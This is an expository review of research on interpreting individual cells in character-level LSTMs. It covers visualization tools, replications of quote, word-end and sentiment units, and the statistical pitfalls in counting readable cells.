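Strobelt and colleagues found that more than about 500 cells are hard to view at once, and their own phrase network had 650 per layer. They built seven prototypes before the final design. An early one showed each cell as a row in a grid of colours, but this emphasizes which cells are next to each other, and the order of cells in a layer means nothing. Attempts at an overview of all the cells revealed little, so the tool depends on the user to pick a stretch of text.

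The LSTMVis paper also states that the tool can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm or reject it. The user chooses the stretch of text, the threshold and the conditions at either end, and can keep adjusting them until the matches look good. Some adjustment is necessary, but it means that a tidy list of matches is partly a result of the adjusting. A user could guard against this by settling these choices on one half of the text and looking at the matches only in the other half.

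LSTMVis finds cells but, like the coloured text of 2015, doesn't show whether the network uses them. It can also find groups of cells, which *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* lists among the things simple visualization misses, but only if each cell in the group crosses the threshold by itself.

After LSTMVis was released, other researchers used it on networks that predict the next step of a business process and on networks trained on website privacy policies. Strobelt and colleagues also saw growing interest in using it on genomic data, and a high-school student contacted them after using it to learn about recurrent networks.

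### RNNVis: describing a cell by its response to words

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that plotting one line per cell is impractical for hundreds or thousands of cells. Their tool, RNNVis, summarizes each cell in advance. For a given word, it measures how much the cell's value changes when the network reads the word, and averages this change over every occurrence. Ming and colleagues call this average the cell's expected response to the word. RNNVis then describes the cell by the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative.

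RNNVis next sorts cells and words into matching groups, so that each group of cells responds strongly to its group of words. The screen shows each group of cells as a block of small squares and each group of words as a word cloud, with room for about 20 groups and 2,000 cells. The user gets an overview of a whole layer without first choosing a stretch of text.

In a word-level LSTM with 200 cells per layer, prepositions such as "with" and "for" formed one group and verbs such as "would" and "could" formed another. Cells 48 and 123 both responded strongly to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs, so marking one of these verbs in LSTMVis could select at most one of the two cells.

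Ming and colleagues worked mainly with words, but the method also applies to characters. We can calculate the results it would give for the three cells constructed earlier, using the subtracting version of the line cell and lines of 70 characters.

| Cell | Character | Changes in c | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | `"` | +2 when opening, −2 when closing | 0 |
| Line | newline | +0.88 | +0.88 |
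| Line | any other | −0.0126 | −0.0126 |
| Depth | `{` | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Depth | `}` | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The expected responses describe the depth cell well. The line cell would look like a newline detector, because its count consists of many tiny steps that don't depend on the character. The quote cell would appear not to respond to straight quotation marks, because its two large responses cancel. If the text has separate opening and closing marks, the expected responses are +2 and −2. RNNVis can also plot the spread of a cell's responses to a word, which would reveal the mistake for straight marks because the spread would run from −2 to +2. But the user would need a reason to open that plot for this cell.

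Expected response therefore works well for finding cells that react to particular words, but not cells whose reaction depends on what came before. The context-dependent cells are more interesting for studying long memory.

The tool is more useful for comparing whole networks. Ming and colleagues compared a plain recurrent network with an LSTM, each with two layers of 600 units. The plain network's memory changed much more at each word, as one would expect if the LSTM's gates keep most words from changing most of its cells.

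RNNVis also helped find a fault in training data. The word clouds for a small GRU trained to tell positive from negative restaurant reviews contained few strongly negative words such as "worst". The data had about three positive reviews for each negative one. After Ming and colleagues balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, although balancing may also have changed the test set.

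### Following the whole hidden state

A later tool, described by Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021) in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, plots the entire hidden state after each word as a point on a plane, instead of examining individual cells. It uses t-SNE, a method that tends to place points close together on the plane if they were close in the original space. A text becomes a path through this map, and the colour of each point shows what answer the network would give if the text ended there.

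The demonstration used an LSTM with a single layer of 100 units that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. The points formed a band running from clearly negative to clearly positive. In one review, the path jumped to the positive end when the network read an actress's name, which suggests that it had learned to associate some names with good reviews.

This map is of little use for finding which cells hold which facts. When a quote cell flips, one coordinate out of a hundred changes, but many others change with every word, so the flip may not be visible. Garcia and colleagues also warn that a long line on the map doesn't always mean a large change in the hidden state, because t-SNE distorts distances. The tool is better for finding the word where a classifier went wrong.

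### Scoring every cell against a rule

DeepBase, the tool that Sellam and colleagues tested on the parenthesis language, produces numbers instead of pictures. The user writes a short function that labels each character, for instance with 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside. DeepBase then calculates how well each cell's value matches the labels, using correlation or another measure, and returns a table of scores. The 2015 study lacked this kind of score. It also avoids the problem with signs, since a cell whose value goes low inside quotations has a strong negative correlation.

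Sellam and colleagues calculate that storing the values of just 128 units over 6.2 million characters, the length of the Linux text, takes 3.1 GB. DeepBase therefore processes the text in blocks and stops once the scores have settled, often after a few thousand short samples.

Testing many cells against many rules also produces some high scores by chance. In their speed tests, Sellam and colleagues compared up to 194,560 pairs of cells and rules. They recommend a second check, in which the program changes one symbol in the text and records how the high-scoring cells respond. With this check, they discovered that their "level four" units recognized the digit.

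A scoring program can only test for properties the user has already thought of. A researcher who had never thought of line length would not write a function for it, but might notice in LSTMVis that a marked stretch of text keeps matching the beginnings of lines. The two tools therefore work best when the user first finds a property in LSTMVis and then measures how well a cell tracks it with a scoring program.

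### Is LSTMVis still usable?

Sellam and colleagues counted LSTMVis among the maintained visualization packages in 2018, but it is unclear whether anyone maintains it today. Its creators have since moved on to other kinds of network. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) presented a tool for finding errors in translation models, and *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020) presented one for transformers. The archive entry for the 2021 tool, *Visual Analytics System for Hidden States in Recurrent Neural Networks*, includes demonstration data, so people can try the tool without preparing their own.

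The age of the software matters less than it might. Strobelt and colleagues kept the display separate from the network, and it only needs a file with the cell values at each step. The selection and matching rules are also simple enough to rewrite in a few lines of Python:

```python
# states has one row per character and one column per cell
on = states >= threshold

# cells on from character a to character b, and off just before
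def cells(a, b):
    return on[a:b+1].all(axis=0) & ~on[a-1]

selected = cells(a, b)                  # the marked stretch
found = cells(a2, b2)                   # a candidate stretch

overlap = (selected & found).sum()      # higher ranks first
extra = (found & ~selected).sum()       # lower breaks ties
```

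## Were similar cells found in other character-level networks?

Later researchers found readable units in character-level networks trained on other texts, in other languages and for other tasks. Several follow the ends of words, and the best-known one follows whether a product review is positive or negative. For the quote, line and bracket cells themselves, only informal replications seem to exist. (Some of these studies recorded the hidden state h and others the cell state c, so "unit" below means one coordinate of either.)

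### Looking for the 2015 cells again

The quote cell has at least one informal replication. Towards Data Science's *Visualising LSTM Activations in Keras*, a coding tutorial, trains a two-layer LSTM on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and colours the text by the activation of one cell at a time. Its author looked through all 512 cells and found three with a readable pattern, including cell 189, which is active inside quotations. Quote cells are therefore not limited to networks trained on Tolstoy or built with Karpathy's code. However, one person again picked the cell by eye, without scoring how well it tracked quotations or testing the effect of removing it.

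A tutorial by Edwin Chen on the website TOPBOTS describes a cell similar to the depth cell, in an LSTM trained on artificial strings such as `aaXaXaaYbbbbb`. The number of b's has to match the number of a's, and the X's mean nothing. The cell's value rises until the Y and then falls until the end of the string, and its input gate shuts at every X. A depth cell in C code would have to ignore the letters between braces in the same way. The counters that Suzgun and colleagues found also come from artificial languages, so the evidence for a depth cell in real code is still the 2015 pictures.

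The closest published follow-up on the Linux code used far smaller networks. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, combined LSTMs of 5 to 20 cells with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that moves between a fixed number of states. They hoped that a small LSTM would be easier to interpret if it only had to fill the gaps in the simpler model's predictions. They trained decision trees to predict a single coordinate of the LSTM from the preceding characters, rather than judging colours by eye. In a hybrid with ten LSTM coordinates, most tracked comment symbols, which they take as a sign that the network had spread this information across coordinates.

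They also grouped the LSTM's states into ten clusters. Opening brackets fell into one cluster and closing brackets into another, but the network only has to register the current character to produce this split, not remember that a bracket is open. The ten-coordinate hybrid had a loss of 2.14 per character on held-out Linux code, much worse than the 1.44 of the 2015 n-gram model with three characters of context. Long-range cells would be surprising in a network that predicts so poorly, so their absence isn't evidence against the 2015 finding.

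Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, used a setup much closer to the original. They trained an LSTM with three layers of 512 cells on *War and Peace*, sending the error signal back 100 characters. Its loss on held-out text was 1.66 bits per character, compared with about 1.56 (converted to the same unit) for the best LSTM of 2015.

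However, they studied the top layer's whole hidden state rather than single cells. They recorded it at each character and used a clustering algorithm to find moments when it was similar. They then repeated this for spaces and line breaks only, where the network usually has to predict the first letter of a new word. Most of the resulting clusters (71%) were simple, containing only one or two different words or depending on the punctuation just before. A few followed grammar. One contained the possessive "'s" but not the "'s" of "it's", and another contained about 90% of the modal verbs, such as "will" and "could".

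One cluster is relevant to the quote cell. It consists of the spaces after verbs such as "asked", "replied" and "remarked", and these spaces always follow the end of a quotation. The network may have kept a record that a quotation had just closed, though the closing mark is usually only a word or so back and the verbs themselves suggest dialogue. Comparing "asked" after a quotation with "asked" in ordinary narration would show whether the quotation makes a difference.

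Hiebert and colleagues also clustered the output gates. These clusters followed spelling more closely, with one for nouns like "father" and "daughter". To see what the network had learned about individual words, they averaged the hidden states after each word and found each word's nearest neighbours. The word "deck" occurs once in the novel, as a verb, and its neighbours were "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide". All five are verbs, so the network had apparently learned the part of speech from a single context, though all five also begin with "d".

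More recently, Thomas (2025) rebuilt the text generator with a current programming library in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, and a follow-up post, *Retro Language Models* (2025), goes through the code. The posts concentrate on how such networks work and train, but anyone could use the code to repeat the search for cells. Some of the newest work on these properties looks at transformers instead. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes neurons that detect quotation marks, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes features that follow the position in a line.

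### Units that mark the ends of words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a single layer of 256 LSTM units on the first seven million characters of English Wikipedia. The invented word "indicatement" in the title came from the network's output. To find out what each unit did, they fed the training text back in and listed the five places where the unit's activation was furthest from zero. They describe three of the units that looked meaningful. One responded to closing punctuation, such as the full stop after a date. Another peaked in the middle of words such as "concentra…", where the ending "-tion" is likely. The third, the "word unit", peaked at the ends of words, including shorter words inside longer ones, such as "according" in "accordingly".

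Kementchedjhieva and Lopez conclude that the word unit more likely signals the end of a familiar pattern than predicts a space. Over the whole training text, the correlation between its activation and the probability the network gave to a space coming next was only 0.08.

The low correlation also casts doubt on their interpretation. In English, a space follows most words, so a unit that reliably peaked at word ends should correlate with the predicted space whatever its purpose. They ranked activations by absolute size, so the unit may have been strongly positive at some word ends and strongly negative at others, and the two cancelled out. Or perhaps it responded at only some word ends, and the five strongest contexts made it look more regular than it was. Scoring the unit against the actual word ends would have settled this.

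They did test the network as a whole on morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a second LSTM on top of it to mark where morphemes end. F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false boundaries, was 68.9 for boundaries where a word could also end, as in "drink+ing", but only 27.6 for the others, as in "dis+like". The network seems to have learned about morphemes mainly from the ends of words, which fits the behaviour of the word unit but doesn't show that the unit was responsible. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez warn that they may have been lucky, and that another network might not develop such a unit.

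Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, found similar units under harder conditions. They kept the punctuation in English, German and Italian Wikipedia but removed all the spaces, so no unit could mark word ends just by predicting a space. They trained LSTMs with two or three layers of 1,024 units and plain recurrent networks with two layers of 2,048 units.

To find the units, Hahn and Baroni chose 10,000 positions in the training text, half of them at the end of a word, and calculated each unit's correlation with a label that was 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere. Very few units in each network had a high correlation. Hahn and Baroni missed them at first because they had set a minimum correlation of 0.70, and the best LSTM units reached 0.57 to 0.69. A reviewer persuaded them to look again.

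They set a single threshold for the best unit using 1,000 characters and tested it on a million others. They compared the result with that of a classifier that could use every unit in the hidden layer.

| Language | Best LSTM unit, correlation | Best LSTM unit, F1 | Full LSTM layer, F1 | Best plain unit, F1 | Full plain layer, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 87.7 | 93.0 | 65.6 | 90.5 |
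| German | 0.69 | 86.6 | 91.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Italian | 0.57 | 85.6 | 92.2 | 71.3 | 91.5 |

If one character in five ends a word, marking every character as a word end would give an F1 of 33, so a single LSTM unit does very well. In English, the full plain layer is nearly as good as the full LSTM layer, but its best single unit is far worse. The LSTM's gates could explain this if they make the network more likely to store a fact in one coordinate. However, the plain networks also predicted text less well and differed from the LSTMs in size, so the gates may not be the only cause.

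Hahn and Baroni ran a second test to check whether a unit had memorized common words rather than learned to find boundaries. No word appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, and half the positions were word ends, so chance accuracy was 50%. The best LSTM unit scored 77.5% in English, 80.8% in German and 75.5% in Italian. The language models' own training data may still have included the test words, so the test only ensured that the classifier's threshold was set using different words.

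The errors show that "word end" doesn't quite describe the property. The German unit split *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task") into *haupt*, *auf* and *gabe*, and cut *sie* ("she") out of *sieben* ("seven"). It often treated fixed phrases such as *bis zu* ("up to") as one word. In English, it marked a boundary after "But" in the surname "Buttrich", because the network reads from left to right and hadn't yet reached the remaining letters. Hahn and Baroni conclude that the units track several kinds of linguistic boundary. They did not remove a unit or change its value, so the study doesn't show how much the predictions depended on it.

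### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, went further and changed a unit's value while the network was generating text. They trained a multiplicative LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews. Like Krause's network, it combines gates with character-dependent weights. Its single layer of 4,096 units learned to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always one character. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

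The network learned without any labels for sentiment. Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through it, recorded the cell states at the end of each text, passed them through tanh, and trained a simple classifier on the results. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units and that one of them predicted sentiment almost by itself.

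A threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The unit's values formed two separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. The value also changed within a review. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

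Radford and colleagues then had the network generate reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1 at every step. At 1, the samples included "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 they included "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

This is much stronger evidence than a coloured passage, because it shows that changing the unit changes the output. But Radford and colleagues show only a handful of samples, and they don't report how often the sentiment came out as intended or fixing other units for comparison. Holding the unit at one end of its range for every character is also more extreme than what happens in an ordinary review, where its value rises and falls. The experiment shows that the unit can steer sentiment, but not how much the network normally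 relies on it to handle sentiment.

Radford and colleagues describe the sentiment unit as a scaled-up example of the same phenomenon as the line and quote cells, and suggest that the LSTM's gates, which act on each coordinate separately, may favour both. The sentiment unit tracks something less exact, because no single character makes a review positive in the way that a quotation mark opens or closes a quotation. It therefore has to combine weak evidence from many words.

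### Is the sentiment unit necessary?

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network and again found one unit that strongly predicted sentiment. They report that Nvidia's reproduction found one too. Both units had the opposite sign to the original, but the sign of an LSTM cell is arbitrary. The sentiment unit is therefore better replicated than any cell in the 2015 catalogue.

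They then questioned how important the unit is. Using the weights that Radford and colleagues had released, they trained classifiers with and without it on two sets of sentences from film reviews (SST and MR), a set of customer reviews (CR) and the longer IMDB reviews. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
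| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference, so the other units together held nearly all the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and found that most did better on SST than the sentiment unit alone. Some other single units did almost as well as it did.

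These results count against the claim that almost all the network's information about sentiment is in one unit. But sentiment still seems unusually concentrated there, since it takes a random set of about 100 units to match it. More importantly, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input, after the network had processed the text. The unit was still active during processing and could influence the other units through their gates. Ablating it inside the network would remove that influence too, and might make the network's generated text less consistent in sentiment.

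In their other test, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. On the longer IMDB reviews, one added word did little harm, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.3%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text instead of its final value was barely affected. The final cell state therefore seems to follow the sentiment of the most recent text more than that of the whole review. Radford and colleagues likewise call their unit an estimate of local sentiment, whereas a quote cell has to keep track of the open quotation until it closes.

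### Scoring units in 24 languages

In *Character Eyes*, Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019) used an automatic score to pick units instead of choosing them by eye. Unlike the other networks, theirs were trained on labelled text to tag each word with its part of speech. The researchers trained one tagger for each of 24 languages. Each tagger had two LSTMs with 64 units each, one reading the letters of each word forwards and the other reading them backwards.

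For each unit, they averaged the absolute activation over the letters of a word and sorted the averages into 16 bins. They then calculated the mutual information between the bin b and the part of speech t:

```
PDI = Σ P(t, b) · ln[ P(t, b) / (P(t) · P(b)) ]
```

They call this the POS-Discrimination Index. It is zero if the unit behaves the same way on every part of speech. If nouns and verbs are equally common, and all the nouns fall in one bin and all the verbs in another, the index is ln 2, or 0.69. Computing it doesn't require guessing in advance which words the unit responds to.

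The scores, summed over all 128 units, ranged from 71.0 for Tamil to 8.4 for Hindi, with English at 16.0. Languages that build words from clearly separable pieces, such as Tamil, Hungarian and Turkish, mostly scored near the top. Pinter and colleagues suggest that single units can pick up such regular pieces more easily.

The amount of text may explain part of this ranking, because mutual information comes out too high when there are few examples. If a unit's values were spread evenly over the bins and unrelated to part of speech, its score would still average about 0.4 with 200 words and ten equally common parts of speech. Over 128 units, that adds up to about 50. With 1,000 words, the total would be about 9. Pinter and colleagues scored only words that occurred often in the training text, so small collections would have supplied few. Thai had just 850 training sentences and scored 25.9,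 well above English, although Thai words have few prefixes or suffixes.

Adding more of the high-scoring kind of unit also doesn't always improve a tagger. In English, which puts most grammatical markers at the ends of words, 80% of the units that made up the top half of the total score read backwards. But Pinter and colleagues found that taggers for strongly suffixing languages did 0.22 percentage points better with 128 forward units than with 64 in each direction, and no better with 128 backward units. They suggest that suffixes are harder for forward units to process, so more forward units are necessary.

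### Which properties recur

The clearest evidence of similar cells in other networks is for those that mark boundaries, including word-end units in English, German and Italian and a unit for closing punctuation. There is weaker evidence for cells that track whether something is open or closed, consisting of one quote cell in a tutorial and counters in artificial strings. These findings don't show that boundaries are what such networks most often store in single units, because word ends are easy to label and Hahn and Baroni measured correlations with nothing else.

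The later studies tested their units in different ways. Hahn and Baroni scored theirs on a million characters, which nobody has done for the 2015 quote cell. Radford and colleagues changed a unit's value and found that the generated text changed too. Their experiment would also work well for a quote cell. If the cell were held at its "inside" value, the network should write closing quotation marks where no quotation is open, and a simple program could count them.

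## What share of the cells can be read?

The most often repeated figure is that roughly 5% of the cells in these networks are interpretable. It comes from one sentence in Karpathy's May 2015 blog post, where he also writes that a large portion of the cells do nothing interpretable.

### Where the 5% comes from

Karpathy doesn't state how many cells the 5% estimate covers, what a cell had to do to count, or which network the cells came from. The networks in the post vary in size. One trained on essays had two layers of 512 cells, so 5% would be about 51 of its 1,024 cells. One trained on Shakespeare had three layers of 512, so 5% would be about 77 of 1,536. The Linux networks had about 10 million weights in three layers, so they must have had roughly 2,100 cells, and 5% of those is about 100.

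The post's Wikipedia pictures don't help reconstruct the estimate. Karpathy describes the coloured cell as randomly chosen, but he picked the four examples because they looked interesting.

The paper gives no percentage for its cells. In both the June 2015 version and the 2016 workshop version, Karpathy and colleagues write that "multiple interpretable cells do in fact exist". The paper labels its largest networks "512", but that is the size of a single-layer LSTM with about the same number of weights. According to the supplement, the best *War and Peace* LSTM had three layers of 241 cells and the best Linux LSTM had two layers of 310, so 5% of the cells would be about 36 of 723 and 31 of 620. The published pictures show five cells with a named function, or 0.4% of the two networks together, but Karpathy and colleagues chose these as examples, not as a full list.

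Karpathy and colleagues drew one random sample, of 20 cells, to plot the distribution of tanh(c). If they had coloured text by the values of randomly chosen cells, they could have estimated the share of readable cells with a known margin of error, although 20 cells would be too few. If 5% of cells are readable, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. If a sample of 200 contained ten readable cells, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 2% to 9%.

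### Other counts

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez counted about 40 units out of 256 (16%) with a pattern that looked meaningful to the human eye in a character-level LSTM trained on Wikipedia. The coding tutorial that describes a quote cell in a network trained on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* reports three readable cells out of 512.

| Network | Readable | Share | How people judged the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
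| *Alice* tutorial | 3 of 512 | 0.6% | By eye, from coloured text |
| Karpathy, blog post | Not given | About 5% | Not stated |
| Kementchedjhieva and Lopez | About 40 of 256 | 16% | By eye, from each unit's five strongest contexts |
| Suzgun and colleagues, six kinds of bracket | 6 of 8 | 75% | By eye, from plots of the cell state |

These networks differ in size, training text and quality, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from how people judged the cells. But Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's test is clearly easy to pass, because a unit's five strongest contexts only need to have something in common, whatever the unit does in the rest of a text of several million characters.

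Strobelt and colleagues give no number, but they used LSTMVis on more networks. They report that single cells rarely had a clear meaning in models of text or biological sequences, except for cells that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. This is compatible with 5%, since one cell in twenty is also rare, and some of the 2015 cells tracked quotes and brackets. However, "rarely" is their impression across very different networks, including translation systems, summarizers, classifiers, and both word-level and character-level language models.

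They found more meaningful cells in the model trained on chords, and the bracket network of Suzgun and colleagues is a more extreme case. In a language with six kinds of bracket that only have to balance separately, the network has to keep six counts and remember almost nothing else. A network trained on *War and Peace* also has to spell thousands of words and predict which one comes next. Much of its memory probably holds information that can't be described briefly. The share of readable cells therefore depends partly on the text.

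The share of readable cells also depends on the task studied. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) examines how an LSTM makes a verb agree with its subject. Only two cells specialized in carrying singular or plural across a long gap between the two words. When the subject and verb were close together, a more distributed mechanism handled agreement, so a researcher who tested only short gaps might report no number cells.

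None of these counts of readable cells is based on a score with a stated cut-off, and nobody appears to have published such a count for a character-level LSTM trained on ordinary text. Hahn and Baroni came closest with their correlations for word ends, but they counted no cells until they lowered their cut-off.

### How the definition changes the count

A hypothetical example shows how much a quote cell's score depends on the test. A 10,000-character passage from a novel has 40 quotations, containing 3,000 of those characters. The cell switches on at every opening quotation mark. In 24 quotations it stays on until the closing mark, but in the other 16 it switches off at a full stop partway through, missing 750 quoted characters in total. It is also on for 350 characters of narration.

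| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The five highest values all lie inside quotations | Yes | Pass |
| Correlation with "inside a quotation" is at least 0.5 | 0.73 | Pass |
| At least 90% of characters are right | 89% | Fail |
| On from start to end in at least 90% of quotations | 60% | Fail |

This cell would look perfect in a coloured passage with one or two short quotations. The last test is the most relevant to prediction, because the cell's value matters most just before a closing mark. In 16 of the 40 quotations, the cell has already switched off by then. The 89% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a cell that never switched on would be right on 70% of the characters.

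Each test also needs a rule for when a cell is on. In the supplement, Karpathy and colleagues point out that tanh(c) has distinct peaks at 0.76 and −0.76. A cell that has just been reset to zero can gain or lose at most 1 in a single step, and tanh(1) is 0.76. A quote cell that starts from zero and makes one full write at the opening mark therefore reaches 0.76. With a threshold of 0.8 on tanh(c), this cell would count as always off, even if it tracked every quotation exactly. With a threshold of 0.7, it counts as on at first, but if it leaks with a forget gate of 0.999, it falls below the threshold after 143 characters, although it still holds most of its value.

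Reading h instead of c can make a cell look either less or more interpretable. A quote cell with a nearly shut output gate may look inactive in h. Another cell might hold c at 1 all the time and open its output gate only inside quotations. It would look like a perfect quote cell in h, but its memory would contain nothing about quotations. That information must come from other cells, through the gate. Karpathy's first pictures in the post show h, and it is unclear whether the 5% refers to h or c.

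The share also depends on which properties people accept as interpretable. Karpathy's 5% refers to cells that are both interpretable and "quite interesting", which presumably excludes a cell that merely responds to the letter e. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez required only a meaningful pattern, which may explain some of the difference between 5% and 16%.

Sellam and colleagues show how to build a long list of properties from a grammar. They trained character-level LSTMs on queries in SQL, a database language, and turned each grammar rule that covers a stretch of text into two yes-or-no labels. The first label is 1 throughout the stretch, and would match a cell that stays on inside brackets. The second is 1 only at the stretch's first and last characters, and would match a cell that reacts only to the brackets themselves. With a short list of properties, a researcher would miss one of these two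 cells. Sellam and colleagues used these networks mainly to measure their program's speed, not to estimate what share of the cells is readable.

They also examined how many units a classifier needs to recognize a property, in a translation model with 500 units per layer. In one layer, the classifier used 9 units for punctuation such as full stops, 62 for conjunctions such as "and", and 372 for verbs. Each of those 372 units may contribute only a little, so they are not all verb detectors. But if every unit that helps to identify some property counts as readable, nearly the whole layer could qualify.

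One can avoid a cut-off by reporting the scores themselves, as Pinter and colleagues did when they summed a score over all the units of a tagger. This doesn't give a simple percentage, but it keeps the difference between a unit that would barely pass and one that would pass easily.

### How chance produces readable cells

Slowly changing cells are especially likely to match a property by accident. In a passage of 1,000 characters, a cell that rises or falls only every few hundred characters changes just a few times, and the text may enter or leave a quotation just as rarely, so the two sets of changes can easily coincide.

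A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let a be the correlation between a cell's values at neighbouring characters, b the same for the label, and n the length of the passage. If the cell and the label are unrelated, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

```
sqrt( (1 + a·b) / (n · (1 − a·b)) )
```

Suppose that b is 0.99, which fits a text that alternates between about 200 characters of narration and 200 of dialogue.

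| Length of passage | Fast cell (a = 0) | Slow cell (a = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 characters | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 300,000 characters | 0.002 | 0.02 |

In the short passage, about one in twenty unrelated slow cells would have a correlation above 0.62 or below −0.62. The survey *Language Cognition and Language Computation* (2023) reports a finding by Chien and colleagues that about 15% of an LSTM's units carry information over long timescales. At that rate, 108 of the 723 cells in the *War and Peace* network would be slow, and about five of them would match the quotation label by chance. If the researcher tried ten unrelated slow properties, about 43 of the slow cells would match at least one, more than the 36 cells that make up 5% of the network.

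This calculation somewhat understates the evidence in the published pictures. The quote cell of 2015 rises at the opening quotation mark and drops at the closing one, and an unrelated cell would rarely change at exactly those two characters. A coincidental match is a greater risk for cells that change gradually, such as one that seems to fade over a paragraph, because they have no sharp changes to check against the text.

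Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from the brain. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* examines neurons that appear to track how much reward an animal expects from an action. These expectations change slowly as the animal learns, and the activity of many neurons also changes slowly, so the two can correlate even when they are unrelated.

A longer text removes most of the chance matches, as the second row of the table shows, but it doesn't separate properties that occur together. Dialogue in a novel contains more question marks and uses of "you" than narration does, so a cell that tracked either would correlate with quotations in any amount of text.

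Trying more properties produces more chance matches, even for fast cells. Sellam and colleagues' standard speed test has 97,280 pairs of units and labels. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by accident, there would be about 97 false matches.

### Baselines for a count

To estimate the number of chance matches, a researcher can slide the labels along the text by many thousands of characters and count again. The shifted labels change as slowly as the real ones but no longer belong to the same passages. If 30 cells pass with the real labels and an average of 4 pass with shifted labels, about 26 of the matches are probably not due to chance. Shuffling the labels one character at a time would not work, because they would change quickly and hardly any cell would match them. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* recommends a permutation test, which rests on the same idea,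 but warns that it is still hard to tell exactly what a neuron represents.

An untrained copy of the network shows which patterns come from the architecture and the text without any learning. In the translation model of Sellam and colleagues, a classifier could recognize full stops as well from the untrained copy's units as from the trained network's, so a unit that responds to full stops is weak evidence of learning. Verbs and noun phrases were much easier to recognize in the trained network.

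The five-context test of Kementchedjhieva and Lopez especially needs this comparison with an untrained network. Each unit in an untrained network has random weights for every character, so some characters happen to change its activation more than others. The unit's five strongest contexts would often end in the same characters, and a person might well call it a punctuation unit, for example. Without knowing how many of 256 untrained units would look meaningful, we can't tell how many of the 40 reflect something learned.

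For properties that change slowly, though, an untrained LSTM is too weak a baseline. Its forget gates start near 0.5, so it has no slow cells and produces few of the chance matches that a trained network would. A fairer control would keep the trained network's forget gates and randomize the other weights.

A researcher could still adjust the definition until it fits. As with LSTMVis, doing the count on a separate part of the text guards against this. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used the training text, where a unit may also respond to phrases the network has memorized.

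Even a high score that passes these checks may not identify the right cells. Besides the "level four" rule, Sellam and colleagues tried two others on nested parentheses, again changing single characters to check the high-scoring units. These units clearly differed from randomly chosen ones for the rule "this character is a parenthesis", but not for the rule "the current nesting level". Sellam and colleagues connect this with the network's task, which was almost entirely to track the level, so the other units were presumably tracking it too.

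### Automatic scores for transformers

Researchers who study transformers now often use another language model to judge whether a neuron can be read. The model reads the passages where the neuron is most active, writes a short description, and then uses only that description to predict where else the neuron is active. The results are not estimates for LSTMs, because a neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers carries no memory from one step to the next, and most transformer language models read words or pieces of words instead of characters.

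*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports scores of this kind for five-layer transformers trained on short children's stories. In the sparse version, each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a value at each step. The dense versions have no such limit. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and used it to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did. The score is the average share of examples it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

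| Model | Score | 95% interval | Share of readable neurons if the rest are at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 256 neurons per layer | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 | 13% |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 | 21% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 | 33% |
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 | 73% |

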